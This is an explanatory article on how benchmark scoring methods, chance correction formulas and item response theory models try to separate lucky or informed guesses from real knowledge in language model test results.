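# Separating informed guessing from knowledge in language model benchmark scores

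## What is the difference between a guess and knowledge on a test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an answer key, that researchers use to test and compare language models. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", is called an abstention and counts as not correct. Developers report these scores when they announce new models, customers use them to choose between models, and safety evaluators draw on them to estimate what a model could help someone do.

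Accuracy doesn't measure how a model arrived at its right answers. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can guess the answer to a four-option question one time in four. Concern about guessing is nearly as old as the multiple-choice format, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. Frary (1988) recounts in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* that when such tests spread, critics objected that examinees could score by guessing, and many educators regarded points won that way as ill-gotten.

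### How a model gets its mark

A multiple-choice question has one right answer and several distractors, which are wrong options meant to seem plausible. Its chance level is the accuracy expected from picking at random, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

The simplest way to score a model is to ask it a question and check its reply. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, instructs the model to reply with only a letter from A to D. A short program looks for the letter. If it finds none, a second language model reads the reply and judges whether it gives the correct option.

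Another method takes the model's answer from its probabilities instead of from written text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. An evaluator can end the prompt at "Answer:", read the probabilities of the four letters, rescale them to add up to one, and take the letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of Arabic and Islamic culture, does this, and scores only the letter so that the length of an option's text makes no difference. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends the method because it gives the same result every time and needs no program to interpret a reply. But it requires access to the probabilities, which the makers of several closed and reasoning models do not provide. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, had this problem. For those models,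 evaluators have to mark what the model writes.

Short-answer questions give the model no options to choose from. Balepur and colleagues give the example "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" In the multiple-choice version, the model picks among fuel, energy, matter and electricity. In the short-answer version, it has to produce "energy" itself, and a second model usually compares the reply with the key. This format has become more common. According to Balepur and colleagues, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current rulebook of an independent testing firm, lists nine evaluations in its main index and labels none of them multiple choice.

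A random guess is almost never right when a question has no answer options, but an informed guess can be. A model that answers every question about a capital with the country's largest city will be right about France and wrong about Australia. Guessing also doesn't explain the whole gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores, since people can recognise answers that they cannot produce, as Frary points out.

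Luck can inflate a benchmark score, but the scoring method can also make it too low to reflect what the model knows. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one model in four ways on the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used four-option exam across many academic subjects. Written replies scored 77.2% or 75.2%, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples, and scoring by the probability of each answer letter gave 75.8%. The fourth method read those probabilities at a point in the text where the model was not about to give its letter, and it gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from chance. The scoring method also matters for short answers. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number to the same saved replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The rules gave scores of 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%, and the last rule sometimes picked up a number from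 the middle of the working.

### One answer out of many probabilities

Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to option B, 30% to A, 20% to D and 10% to C. The software that runs it still has to output one letter. It can pick the most probable option, which gives B on every run, or draw at random according to the probabilities, which gives B on about 40% of runs.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$, the software draws answers at the model's own rates. Lower temperatures make the most probable answer more likely, and at 0 the software always picks it. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, unless the developer of the reasoning model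 recommends another value. Because each token in that chain is drawn at random, the distribution over final answers can't be read from any single step and has to be estimated from repeated runs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, and reports the average. It also complains that others who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

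At temperature 0, a model's answer can seem more certain than it is. A model that gives B a probability of 26% and each of the other options slightly less will answer B every time, just as a model that gives B 99% will.

### Kinds of guess

An examinee makes a blind guess when it has no reason to favour one option over another. An informed guess is based on partial knowledge or a cue in the test, but leaves substantial doubt. Partial knowledge is information that makes the examinee more likely to answer correctly without settling the answer. The standard example is elimination, where an examinee who rules out two wrong options out of four and guesses between the other two has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

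Royal and Hedgpeth (2013), in *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, tried to observe these guesses directly. They gave 63 questions from a medical school's exams to 14 of the school's office staff, who had no training in medicine or science, and asked after each question how they had chosen their answer. Picks they described as random were right about 24% of the time. Picks based on partial knowledge, or on hints in the wording and the options, were right 45–49% of the time. On the easy questions, picks based on hints were right slightly more often than those based on partial knowledge. The group was small and reported on its own thinking, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The most informative result is probably that only 70% of answers were right when people said they had not guessed at all.

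Some of the missing 30% was presumably misinformation, a stable, confident preference for a wrong answer. Misinformation lowers a score more than ignorance does, because an examinee who has no idea gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, while one who has ruled out the correct option gets none. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) showed that the expected score under misinformation is lower than under complete ignorance for all six scoring methods it analysed. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking also doesn't show how misinformed an examinee is. It gives zero both to an examinee who is sure of one particular distractor and to one who rejects only the correct option and would accept any of the others, two cases that *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* (Lu, Fowler and Cheng, 2025)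 distinguishes.

Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Modeling person guessing as a random effect*, class a "lucky guess" as an outcome rather than a strategy. The examinee guessed, and the guess happened to be right. The answer alone doesn't show this, because an examinee who knew the answer would have chosen the same letter.

### Two pictures of the examinee

The oldest way of reasoning about guessing assumes that, on each question, the examinee either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options. Frary calls this all-or-none view simplistic, though the classic formula for correcting scores depends on it. If the examinee knows a share $k$ of the answers and every question has $C$ options, the expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/C$.

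In the graded picture, every answer has some probability of being right, from zero to one. Lu and colleagues build on a version from the theory of choice, in which an examinee picks each option with a probability proportional to how correct it seems. Between ignorance and certainty, a right answer is due partly to knowledge and partly to luck, and *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, treats the share of luck as shrinking as knowledge grows. These probabilities are a modelling device for human examinees, but a language model computes them as actual numbers. The all-or-none picture is then a special case in which the model always either puts all the probability on the right option or divides it equally among the options.

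Which picture fits better depends on the questions. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models*, a study of how people take tests, cites evidence that guesses are rarely entirely random, which favours the graded picture. But Lu and colleagues point out that on trivia questions, some examinees may know the fact while the rest have no idea. An average over the two groups then looks like partial knowledge, which no individual examinee has.

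The same thing can happen inside one model's score. Take 100 four-option questions. Model A knows 60 of the answers and guesses blindly on the other 40, where it can expect 10 hits, so it gets 70 right. Model B has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so it too can expect 70. (A model that knew 70 answers and was misinformed about the other 30 would also score 70%.)

This tie assumes that answers are drawn at the model's own probabilities, which means a temperature of 1. Suppose B replies with a single letter and gives the right option a probability of 70% and each distractor 10%. At temperature 1 it scores 70%. At 0.6 the same probabilities yield about 90%, and at 0 they yield 100%, because the right option is always the most likely. A stays at about 70%, because when it considers all four options equally likely, lowering the temperature does not favour the right one. An evaluator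 can therefore raise a benchmark score substantially by lowering the temperature when partial knowledge is widespread.

The two models are useful in different ways. A is always right on 60 questions and wrong three times in four on the rest, so 10 of its 70 right answers are luck. B is not fully reliable on any question but has a reasonable chance on every one. A user benefits from A's knowledge only if something identifies the 60 questions it knows. Otherwise, any one answer from A has a 70% chance of being right, the same as an answer from B.

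The model's own confidence might separate guesses from knowledge. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. B is calibrated if it reports 70% on every question. A is calibrated if it reports 100% on the 60 questions it knows and 25% on the 40 it guesses on, but it is also calibrated if it reports 70% on all of them, since 70% of its answers are right. So a user can't tell from calibration alone which answers to trust.

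### Luck and the word "knowledge"

Philosophers usually don't count a belief that is true by luck as knowledge, but they disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical definitions of knowledge and adapts each to language models. Under one definition, a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a belief has to fit with the examinee's other beliefs, so a guess doesn't count as a belief. Under another, it isn't knowledge because the guesser has no justification for it.

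A justified belief can still be true by luck. In a well-known kind of counterexample, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. He has a reason for his belief, but he is right by accident. According to *Belief in the Machine* (2024), most philosophers since Gettier have agreed that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, but they disagree about what else it requires. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) finds a parallel in language models that take the right action but explain it wrongly.

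One proposal for what a correct guess lacks applies fairly directly to tests. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) summarises this "safety" account as saying that knowledge requires a success that could not easily have been a failure. Model A's 60 answers meet this condition, but its 10 lucky hits do not, because most of them would be wrong if the model guessed again. Model B has the same score, but each of its right answers had a 30% chance of being wrong, so it arguably knows none of the answers.

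Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it does if knowledge requires a sound justification, because it could explain the classification step by step. The same researchers surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

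Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned some of this philosophy into a measurement. They used the internal states of 12 models to estimate the probability each model assigns to a statement. They then measured the statement's stability, which is how often it stays above a threshold when combined with other statements the model does not reject. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. Probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally probable but more stable ones when a user challenged them. A model's high confidence in an answer is therefore weak evidence about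 what it will say as the conversation continues.

"Reliable knowledge" here means that the model gives the right answer with high probability, across wordings and formats, and without help from cues in the test. This is a working standard, and nobody has settled how high the probability must be. Dies and colleagues derive a separate threshold for each model and subject. According to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), even a model that answers a question correctly on 93% of its attempts does not necessarily know the answer.

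## Can a formula subtract the points won by guessing?

Test designers have tried for about a century to remove the points won by lucky guesses from scores. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, W. A. McCall proposed in 1920 to score true-false tests by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. In 1924 K. J. Holzinger described a version for any number of options. Teachers call Holzinger's rule the correction for guessing, and several language model benchmarks now report the same quantity as chance-corrected or normalised accuracy.

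### Counting lucky answers from wrong ones

The rule follows from the all-or-none picture, under which every wrong answer is a failed blind guess. With $C$ options, such guesses fail $C-1$ times for each time they succeed, so $W$ wrong answers imply about $W/(C-1)$ lucky hits among the $R$ right ones. Subtracting those hits gives the corrected score:

$$S = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

With four options, the formula subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a skipped question. A blind guess therefore scores zero on average, since $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 - \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0$.

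Models A and B each get 70 answers right and 30 wrong on average, so both have an expected corrected score of $70 - 30/3 = 60$. That is the number of answers A knows. But B has a 70% chance of getting each question right, so there is no set of 60 questions whose answers it knows. The formula uses only the counts of right and wrong answers, so it can't distinguish the two models.

Even for A, which knows 60 answers, the formula subtracts only the average number of lucky guesses. A's 40 guesses could easily produce 6 or 14 right answers instead of 10. With 14, A has 74 right answers in total and a corrected score of about 65. With 6, it has 66 and a corrected score of about 55.

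### Partial knowledge and misinformation

When an examinee rules out two of four options and guesses between the others, the corrected score for the guess is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$ of a point on average. Thirty such guesses add 10 points on average even though the examinee knows none of the answers, so the corrected score overstates the number of known answers. A teacher might still consider those points fair credit for partial knowledge.

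Misinformation has the opposite effect. A model that knows 70 answers and is misinformed about the other 30 gains no points by guessing, but the formula still subtracts 10 and gives it 60. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reports a similar objection to McCall's rule, which counts every error as a failed guess even when the examinee knew the answer and marked the wrong box. Similarly, if a benchmark's scoring program misreads a model's right answer and marks it wrong, the model loses the point and another third of a point for a guess it didn't make.

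Partial knowledge raises the corrected score and misinformation lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. The total might then be about right, but a reader couldn't tell that from the score alone.

### Why the correction leaves rankings alone

On most benchmarks the model answers every question, so the number of wrong answers is just the number of questions minus the number of right ones. If $a$ is accuracy, the corrected score as a share of all questions is

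$$\frac{S}{N} = a - \frac{1-a}{C-1} = \frac{Ca - 1}{C-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. For a fixed number of options, this is a straight line that rises with accuracy. A model with higher accuracy therefore always has a higher corrected score, and the correction can't change the order of a leaderboard.

On four-option questions, the formula widens the gaps between models' scores by a factor of 4/3. For example, accuracies of 70% and 67% become corrected scores of 60% and 56%. But the random error in each score grows by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell which model is better.

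*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reviewed 258 sources and found 21 ways of scoring a single-answer question, with results between −3 and +1 points. An examinee who knows half the answers on a five-option test has an expected score between −60% and 92%, depending on the rule. (The 92% comes from a rule called "fair penalty", which awards 0.8 points for a wrong answer.) Only Holzinger's rule gives the same expected score for the same knowledge regardless of the number of options. The review still recommends one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, with a pass mark that takes chance into account, partly because penalties make a score depend in part on the examinee's willingness to take risks.

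*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) used simulated exams to test whether penalties lead to better pass-or-fail decisions. The exams had up to 300 five-option questions. Each examinee had a fixed probability $k$ of answering from knowledge and otherwise guessed blindly. Those with $k$ of at least 0.5 deserved to pass. The researchers scored the exams by plain accuracy, by Holzinger's rule and by right minus wrong. They set the pass marks at 60%, 50% and 20% respectively, the expected scores for an examinee with $k = 0.5$. All three rules passed and failed exactly the same examinees, as follows from the algebra.

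Longer tests led to more correct decisions. When the examinees' $k$ values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 90% of decisions were correct after 24 questions and 95% after 94. When more of the examinees were close to the cutoff, it took 71 questions to reach 90% and about 300 to reach 95%. An examinee with $k = 0.45$ still had a 9% chance of passing after 300 questions. At $k = 0.49$, it would take more than 10,000 questions to have a 95% chance of a correct decision.

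The simulation left out partial knowledge and did not let anyone skip a question, so it can't predict how real examinees would react to a penalty. But it does apply to claims that a model has passed some threshold, such as the score of a human expert. Adding questions makes such a claim more reliable, but subtracting points after the model has answered every question does not.

### Tests with different numbers of options

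The correction can change a ranking when the number of options varies. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% on a two-option test, 46.7% on a four-option test and 55.6% on a ten-option test.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, began normalising scores in this way in 2024 for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that raw averages had made the ten-option test MMLU-Pro look harder than the four-option science test GPQA. After normalisation, the average score was lower on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, because most models at the time did little better than chance on GPQA.

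Normalising also changes how much each test counts in an average. One percentage point of accuracy becomes two points on a two-option test but remains one point on a test where the model writes its own answer. Suppose model X scores 50% on a written test and 70% on a two-option test, while model Y scores 38% and 80%. X leads the raw averages by 60 to 59, but Y leads the normalised averages by 49 to 45. The drawback is that the extra weight goes to tests with few options, where blind guessing adds the most noise.

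Other evaluations normalise scores for the same reason. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) combines question formats with two and three options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately, so a wrong answer loses a full point on a two-option question and a quarter of a point on a five-option question. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different scores. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) takes its correction directly from educational testing and applies it to models that read charts.

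Developers also use chance-normalised scores to track progress in training. CORE combines 22 evaluations into a score that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result, according to *core metric*, a documentation page for the training project nanochat. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scores about 0.257. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating that score with about three hours of training that cost $73.

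### Scores below chance

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets any score below chance to 0, and this rule alone causes the reversal in its example of how normalising can change a ranking. One model scores 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-option test, and another scores 10% and 40%. The first leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. Normalising turns the 52% into 4% and the 40% into 0%, so the second leads by 5 to 2. Without the rule, the 40% would become −20%, and the first model would still lead, by 2 to −5.

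Replacing negative scores makes sense if they are due to bad luck, but it hides misinformation, which can also push a model below chance. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models interpret sensor data from industrial robots, reports negative scores unchanged. On questions about the current state of a machine, two of six language models scored −1.8% and −0.3%. Scores so close to zero are weak evidence of misinformation. But four of the six models did worse than a simple baseline that combined linear regression with random picks, which scored +4.3%.

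The correction also depends on knowing the chance level, which is easy to work out for multiple-choice questions but much harder when the model has to predict a series of numbers and gets credit for coming close. On one such task in *FactoryBench*, the simple baseline scored +37.2% after correction. *FactoryBench* concludes that the assumed chance level was wrong and that every model's score on that part of the benchmark was partly an artefact.

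### Skipped questions

Correcting for guessing can also change rankings when examinees leave questions blank. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and skips the rest, while another knows 55 and guesses on the other 45. The second model can expect about 66 right answers, so it ranks higher on accuracy. The corrected scores are 60 for the first model and 55 for the second, which puts the more knowledgeable model first.

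Instead of subtracting points for wrong answers, an examiner can give each skipped question the $1/C$ of a point that a blind guess would earn on average. E. F. Lindquist described this method in 1951, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. With $O$ skipped questions, the score is

$$R + \frac{O}{C} = \frac{C-1}{C}\left(R - \frac{W}{C-1}\right) + \frac{N}{C}$$

The right-hand side multiplies Holzinger's score by one constant and adds another, so the two methods rank examinees identically for the same set of answers. However, people might respond differently to a bonus than to a penalty.

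The option to abstain may change rankings little on easy tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) told 31 models that they could abstain and that they would lose $1/(C-1)$ points for each wrong answer. On ARC, a test of school science, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by plain accuracy, where 1 would mean an identical order. Just rewording the usual prompt gave a correlation of 0.93. Models rarely abstained on ARC, and the correction cannot change the order when no model abstains.

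### The chance that a right answer was known

Holzinger's formula adjusts the total without identifying which right answers were lucky guesses. Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, scored each question separately. In the simplest version, an examinee's knowledge of a question is either 1 or 0, and the score estimates that value so as to minimise the average squared error. If a share $\lambda$ of the population knows the answer and everyone else guesses blindly, the share who answer correctly is $p = \lambda + (1-\lambda)/C$, which is the all-or-none formula applied to people instead of questions. A wrong answer scores 0 and a right answer scores $\lambda/p$, the probability that someone who answered correctly knew the answer.

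On a four-option question that 70% of people answer correctly, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and a right answer scores 0.86. If only 30% answer correctly, $\lambda$ is about 0.07 and a right answer scores 0.22, because most of those who got it right had guessed. Chernoff's method can therefore change a ranking even when everyone answers every question and all questions have the same number of options. Oddly, right answers to hard questions earn less than right answers to easy ones. Chernoff also found fundamental difficulties in combining question scores into an exam score.

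Chernoff also applied the approach to more complicated cases, including partial knowledge, which makes $\lambda$ hard to estimate. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the population can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two. The share of right answers is then $\lambda + \mu/2 + (1-\lambda-\mu)/4$. If 70% of people answer correctly, 60% might know the answer while the other 40% guess blindly, or 40% might know it while the other 60% guess between two options. Knowledge accounts for 86% of the right answers in the first case and 57% in the second.

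The same ambiguity limits what a corrected score can establish about one model. Let $k$ be the share of answers the model knows and $q$ its accuracy on the remaining questions. Its overall accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)q$, so

$$k = \frac{a-q}{1-q}$$

If the model guesses blindly on everything it doesn't know, $q$ is $1/C$ and $k$ equals the corrected score. For the same accuracy, partial knowledge makes $q$ higher and $k$ lower. The corrected score is therefore an upper limit on $k$, provided that the model does no worse than chance on the questions it doesn't know. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions knows at most 60% of the answers, ignoring random error in the score, and it may reliably know none of them, like model B. If misinformation pushes $q$ below chance, the limit fails and the model could know as many as 70%.

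## Can the pattern of right and wrong answers reveal who is guessing?

A total score doesn't show which questions a model got right. Suppose other models found 60 of the 100 questions easy and 40 hard, and model A knows the answers to only the easy ones. A would then average 60 right answers on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones. Model B, with its 70% chance on every question, would average 42 and 28. Both average 70 in total, but the split shows that A does no better than chance on the hard questions.

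This works only if A's gaps are more likely to be on questions that are generally harder. If the gaps were spread evenly across easy and hard questions, A's expected scores would also be 42 and 28, and nobody could tell A from B.

Test designers analyse patterns of right and wrong answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each examinee's ability and each question's properties from a single table of those answers.

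### Ability, difficulty and a floor

Each examinee has an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, $s$ is 50%. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply $s$ rises with ability. With $a = 1$, $s$ is 88% for an examinee whose ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% for an examinee two units below it. With $a = 2$, those values are 98% and 2%. The one-parameter version uses the same $a$ for every question.

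As ability falls, $s$ approaches zero, which makes no sense for a four-option question that anyone can guess. Ormerod (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, calls this a limiting assumption. The three-parameter version adds a floor $c$, often called the guessing parameter:

$$P = c + (1-c)s$$

This is the all-or-none formula with $s$ in place of the share of known answers. If $c = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$, then $P = 0.625$. On the all-or-none reading, the examinee knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses with a 25% chance of success. Lucky guesses then account for 0.125 of the 0.625, so a given right answer has a 20% chance of being a guess. That chance is 69% for a weaker examinee with $s = 0.1$ and 3% for a stronger one with $s = 0.9$.

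Maximum likelihood, the standard method for estimating ability, weights the result on each question by $a \times s/P$, where $s/P$ is the probability that a right answer was known. A's 10 right answers on hard questions therefore add little to its estimated ability. The one-parameter version without a floor gives A and B the same estimated ability because it uses only the number of right answers, which is the same for both.

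The 20% figure, however, depends on the all-or-none reading. In *Expectation-Maximization-Maximization*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018) read the same formula in a different order: the examinee guesses correctly with probability $c$, and ability matters only in the remaining cases. Guesses then account for 0.25 of the 0.625 probability of a right answer, or 40%, although in half of those cases the examinee could have solved the question anyway. Both readings predict the same rate of right answers for every examinee and question, so test data can't show which is correct. Neither reading identifies which right answers were guesses, because every right answer given under these conditions has the same probability of being one, about 20% or 40% depending on the reading.

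### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Only examinees whose ability is well below a question's difficulty provide much evidence about its floor, and an easy question may have almost no such examinees. Zheng and colleagues cite an older estimate that acceptable precision takes about 10,000 examinees, and as many as 1,000,000 for some questions. With fewer examinees, quite different combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can produce nearly the same curve over the range of abilities tested, as Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*.

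When all questions have the same discrimination, two descriptions can match exactly. Consider a question with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a floor of 25%. The chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta} + 0.25}{e^{\theta} + 1}$$

Each examinee's $P$ stays the same if we remove the floor, lower the difficulty so that $e^{b}$ falls from 1 to 0.75, and raise every examinee's ability so that $e^{\theta}$ grows by 0.25. Higher ability then accounts for the success previously attributed to guessing. A small enough adjustment of this kind also works for a whole test of equally discriminating questions with floors above zero.

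Researchers disagreed about whether this problem extends to the full three-parameter version. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2015) presented a theorem that it does. According to Noventa and colleagues, a later correction by Wu showed that four examinees of different abilities and two questions of different discrimination are enough to rule out such exact ties, apart from the choice of scale. Wu's result applies when every examinee's ability is a separate unknown. It concerns what unlimited data could establish, so it is little help to an evaluator with results from 100 models.

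A common workaround is to fix the floor at chance, as Kearns (2025) does for benchmark scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Zheng and colleagues call this itself a rough guess. According to *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, real floors can be lower than chance because weak examinees use what little judgement they have and choose attractive wrong answers. Partial knowledge can instead raise success above chance.

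### Guessing as a trait of the examinee

Even a precise floor would be the same for every examinee. It couldn't distinguish a weak examinee who can rule out two of four options, and so has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, from one who has no idea and has a 25% chance. The formula also assumes that guesses succeed equally often at every level of ability, but partial knowledge should make more able examinees better at guessing.

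Sideridis and Alghamdi describe an earlier model by Zhu, Wang and Tao in which the success rate of guesses starts at chance and rises with ability, so two examinees of equal ability guess equally well. Sideridis and Alghamdi instead give each examinee a personal floor $g$, which applies to every question and varies independently of ability.

In simulated exams with 100 to 1,000 examinees and 6 to 40 questions, the typical error in the estimated floors was about 0.42 with one floor per question and 0.14 to 0.17 with personal floors. Personal floors also reduced the error in difficulty from about 1.4 units to between 0.2 and 0.5. They improved ability estimates much less, for example from an error of 0.82 to 0.75 with 1,000 examinees and 40 questions.

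The simulation's design favoured personal floors, because the researchers generated the answers from their own model. They also set the average floor at about 50%, twice the chance level for a four-option question, while the rival model started from the assumption that floors are near chance. The results show how badly a model with one floor per question can fail if guessing is a personal trait, but they are not evidence that people or language models have such a trait.

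### A curve for every option

All of these versions treat wrong answers as interchangeable. In 1972 R. Darrell Bock proposed the nominal response model, which gives each option its own curve. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models.

In Bock's version, option $k$ has a score $u_k = a_k\theta + h_k$, where $h_k$ is its general appeal and $a_k$ sets how that appeal changes with ability. The probability of choosing it is

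$$P_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the options. Suppose that the right answer has a slope of 1.5 and an appeal of −0.5, a tempting distractor has 0.5 and 1, and two poor distractors each have −1 and −0.25. The choices then change with ability as follows.

| Ability | Right answer | Tempting distractor | Each poor distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 27% | 35% |
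| 1 | 35% | 58% | 4% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |

An examinee who picks a tempting wrong answer is probably more able than one who picks an implausible one. Fei and colleagues give an example from a school science test, where the right answer is the Sun and models with partial knowledge tend to pick "Saturn".

Their adaptation adds three properties of the language model being tested. The first two change the score to

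$$u_k = r(a_k\theta + h_k + v_k)$$

Here $v_k$ is the model's preference for an answer position, such as a habit of choosing B regardless of its content. The sharpness $r$ scales the gaps between scores, as a change in temperature does, so that a model isn't rated less able just because it spreads its probabilities widely.

The third property is a fallback for questions that are too hard. Each model has a set of fallback scores $f_k$, one per position, and the probabilities come from a blend, $(1-G)u_k + Gf_k$. The weight $G$ lies between 0 and 1:

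$$G = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w - \kappa(\theta - b))}}$$

It grows as difficulty $b$ rises relative to ability. All models share the constants $w$ and $\kappa$, which set where the change happens and how sudden it is, but each model has its own fallback pattern.

In the table's first row, the right answer has a chance of only 2%. If $G$ is 0.9 and the fallback treats every position equally, that chance rises to 20%, close to that of a blind guess. The formula blends scores before it turns them into probabilities, so $G$ isn't simply the share of answers that are guesses.

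Fei and colleagues fitted this to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. The models had between 70 million and 235 billion parameters and were released between February 2019 and May 2026. The questions had two to ten options. For each model and question, they recorded the probability of each option letter immediately after the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

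### What wrong answers add

Fei and colleagues compared statistical models by fitting each one to four-fifths of the results and predicting the rest. One of them, a four-parameter model, caps the chance of a correct answer below 100% because even able examinees make careless mistakes.

| Statistical model | Right or wrong predicted correctly | Chosen option predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 81.6% | 63.7% |
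| Three-parameter | 82.3% | 64.2% |
| Four-parameter | 82.3% | 64.3% |
| Bock's original, using chosen options | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| Fei and colleagues' version | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| The same without the fallback | 83.8% | 70.5% |

The new version makes the best predictions, especially of which option a language model will choose. However, the fallback improves them by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing sharpness or position preference has a similarly small effect on predicting right and wrong answers, so the three additions may partly substitute for one another. There is therefore only weak evidence that language models switch to a separate guessing pattern on hard questions, even though the full model fits well.

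The evidence that wrong answers carry information is stronger. Fisher information measures how precisely a result estimates an examinee's ability. The researchers calculated that knowing which option a model chose provides, on average, 101% more Fisher information per question than knowing only whether the model was right. That is roughly the gain from doubling the length of the test, and there was a gain on every benchmark.

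They also estimated the abilities of models left out of the fitting, using only the distractors those models had chosen. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from complete results, compared with 0.98 when they used only whether each answer was right or wrong. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated, because the complete results include the same wrong answers. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Holzinger's correction, which assumes that every error is a failed blind guess. Blind guesses would spread across the distractors in the same way for strong and weak models.

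In many recent benchmarks, the average question has more than one distractor that is the most likely choice at some level of ability. A model at that level always picks the distractor at temperature 0, so it scores worse on the question than it would at temperature 1, and its partial knowledge lowers its score.

Fei and colleagues' ability estimates also matched human preferences better than plain accuracy did. Across 48 models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between pairs of replies, compared with 0.87 for accuracy. This supports using the method to rank models, but not to detect guessing, because Arena voters don't judge whether a model guessed.

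### Auditing the questions

Researchers also use item response theory to look for faulty benchmark questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks to fit a four-parameter version to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Estimated floors were highest on three multiple-choice tests. The paper suggests that an unusually high floor on an individual question may mean that the question or its answer appeared in the models' training data (contamination).

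The floor is an estimate of how often the weakest models answer a question correctly, for whatever reason. Guessing could produce a high floor, but so could an easy question that weak models can really answer. The results also give a reason to doubt that the floor measures guessing, because HumanEval, a test in which models write computer programs, had a higher average floor than the four-option GPQA Diamond, and blind luck almost never produces a working program. In addition, 12 right-or-wrong results per question are very few for estimating four properties.

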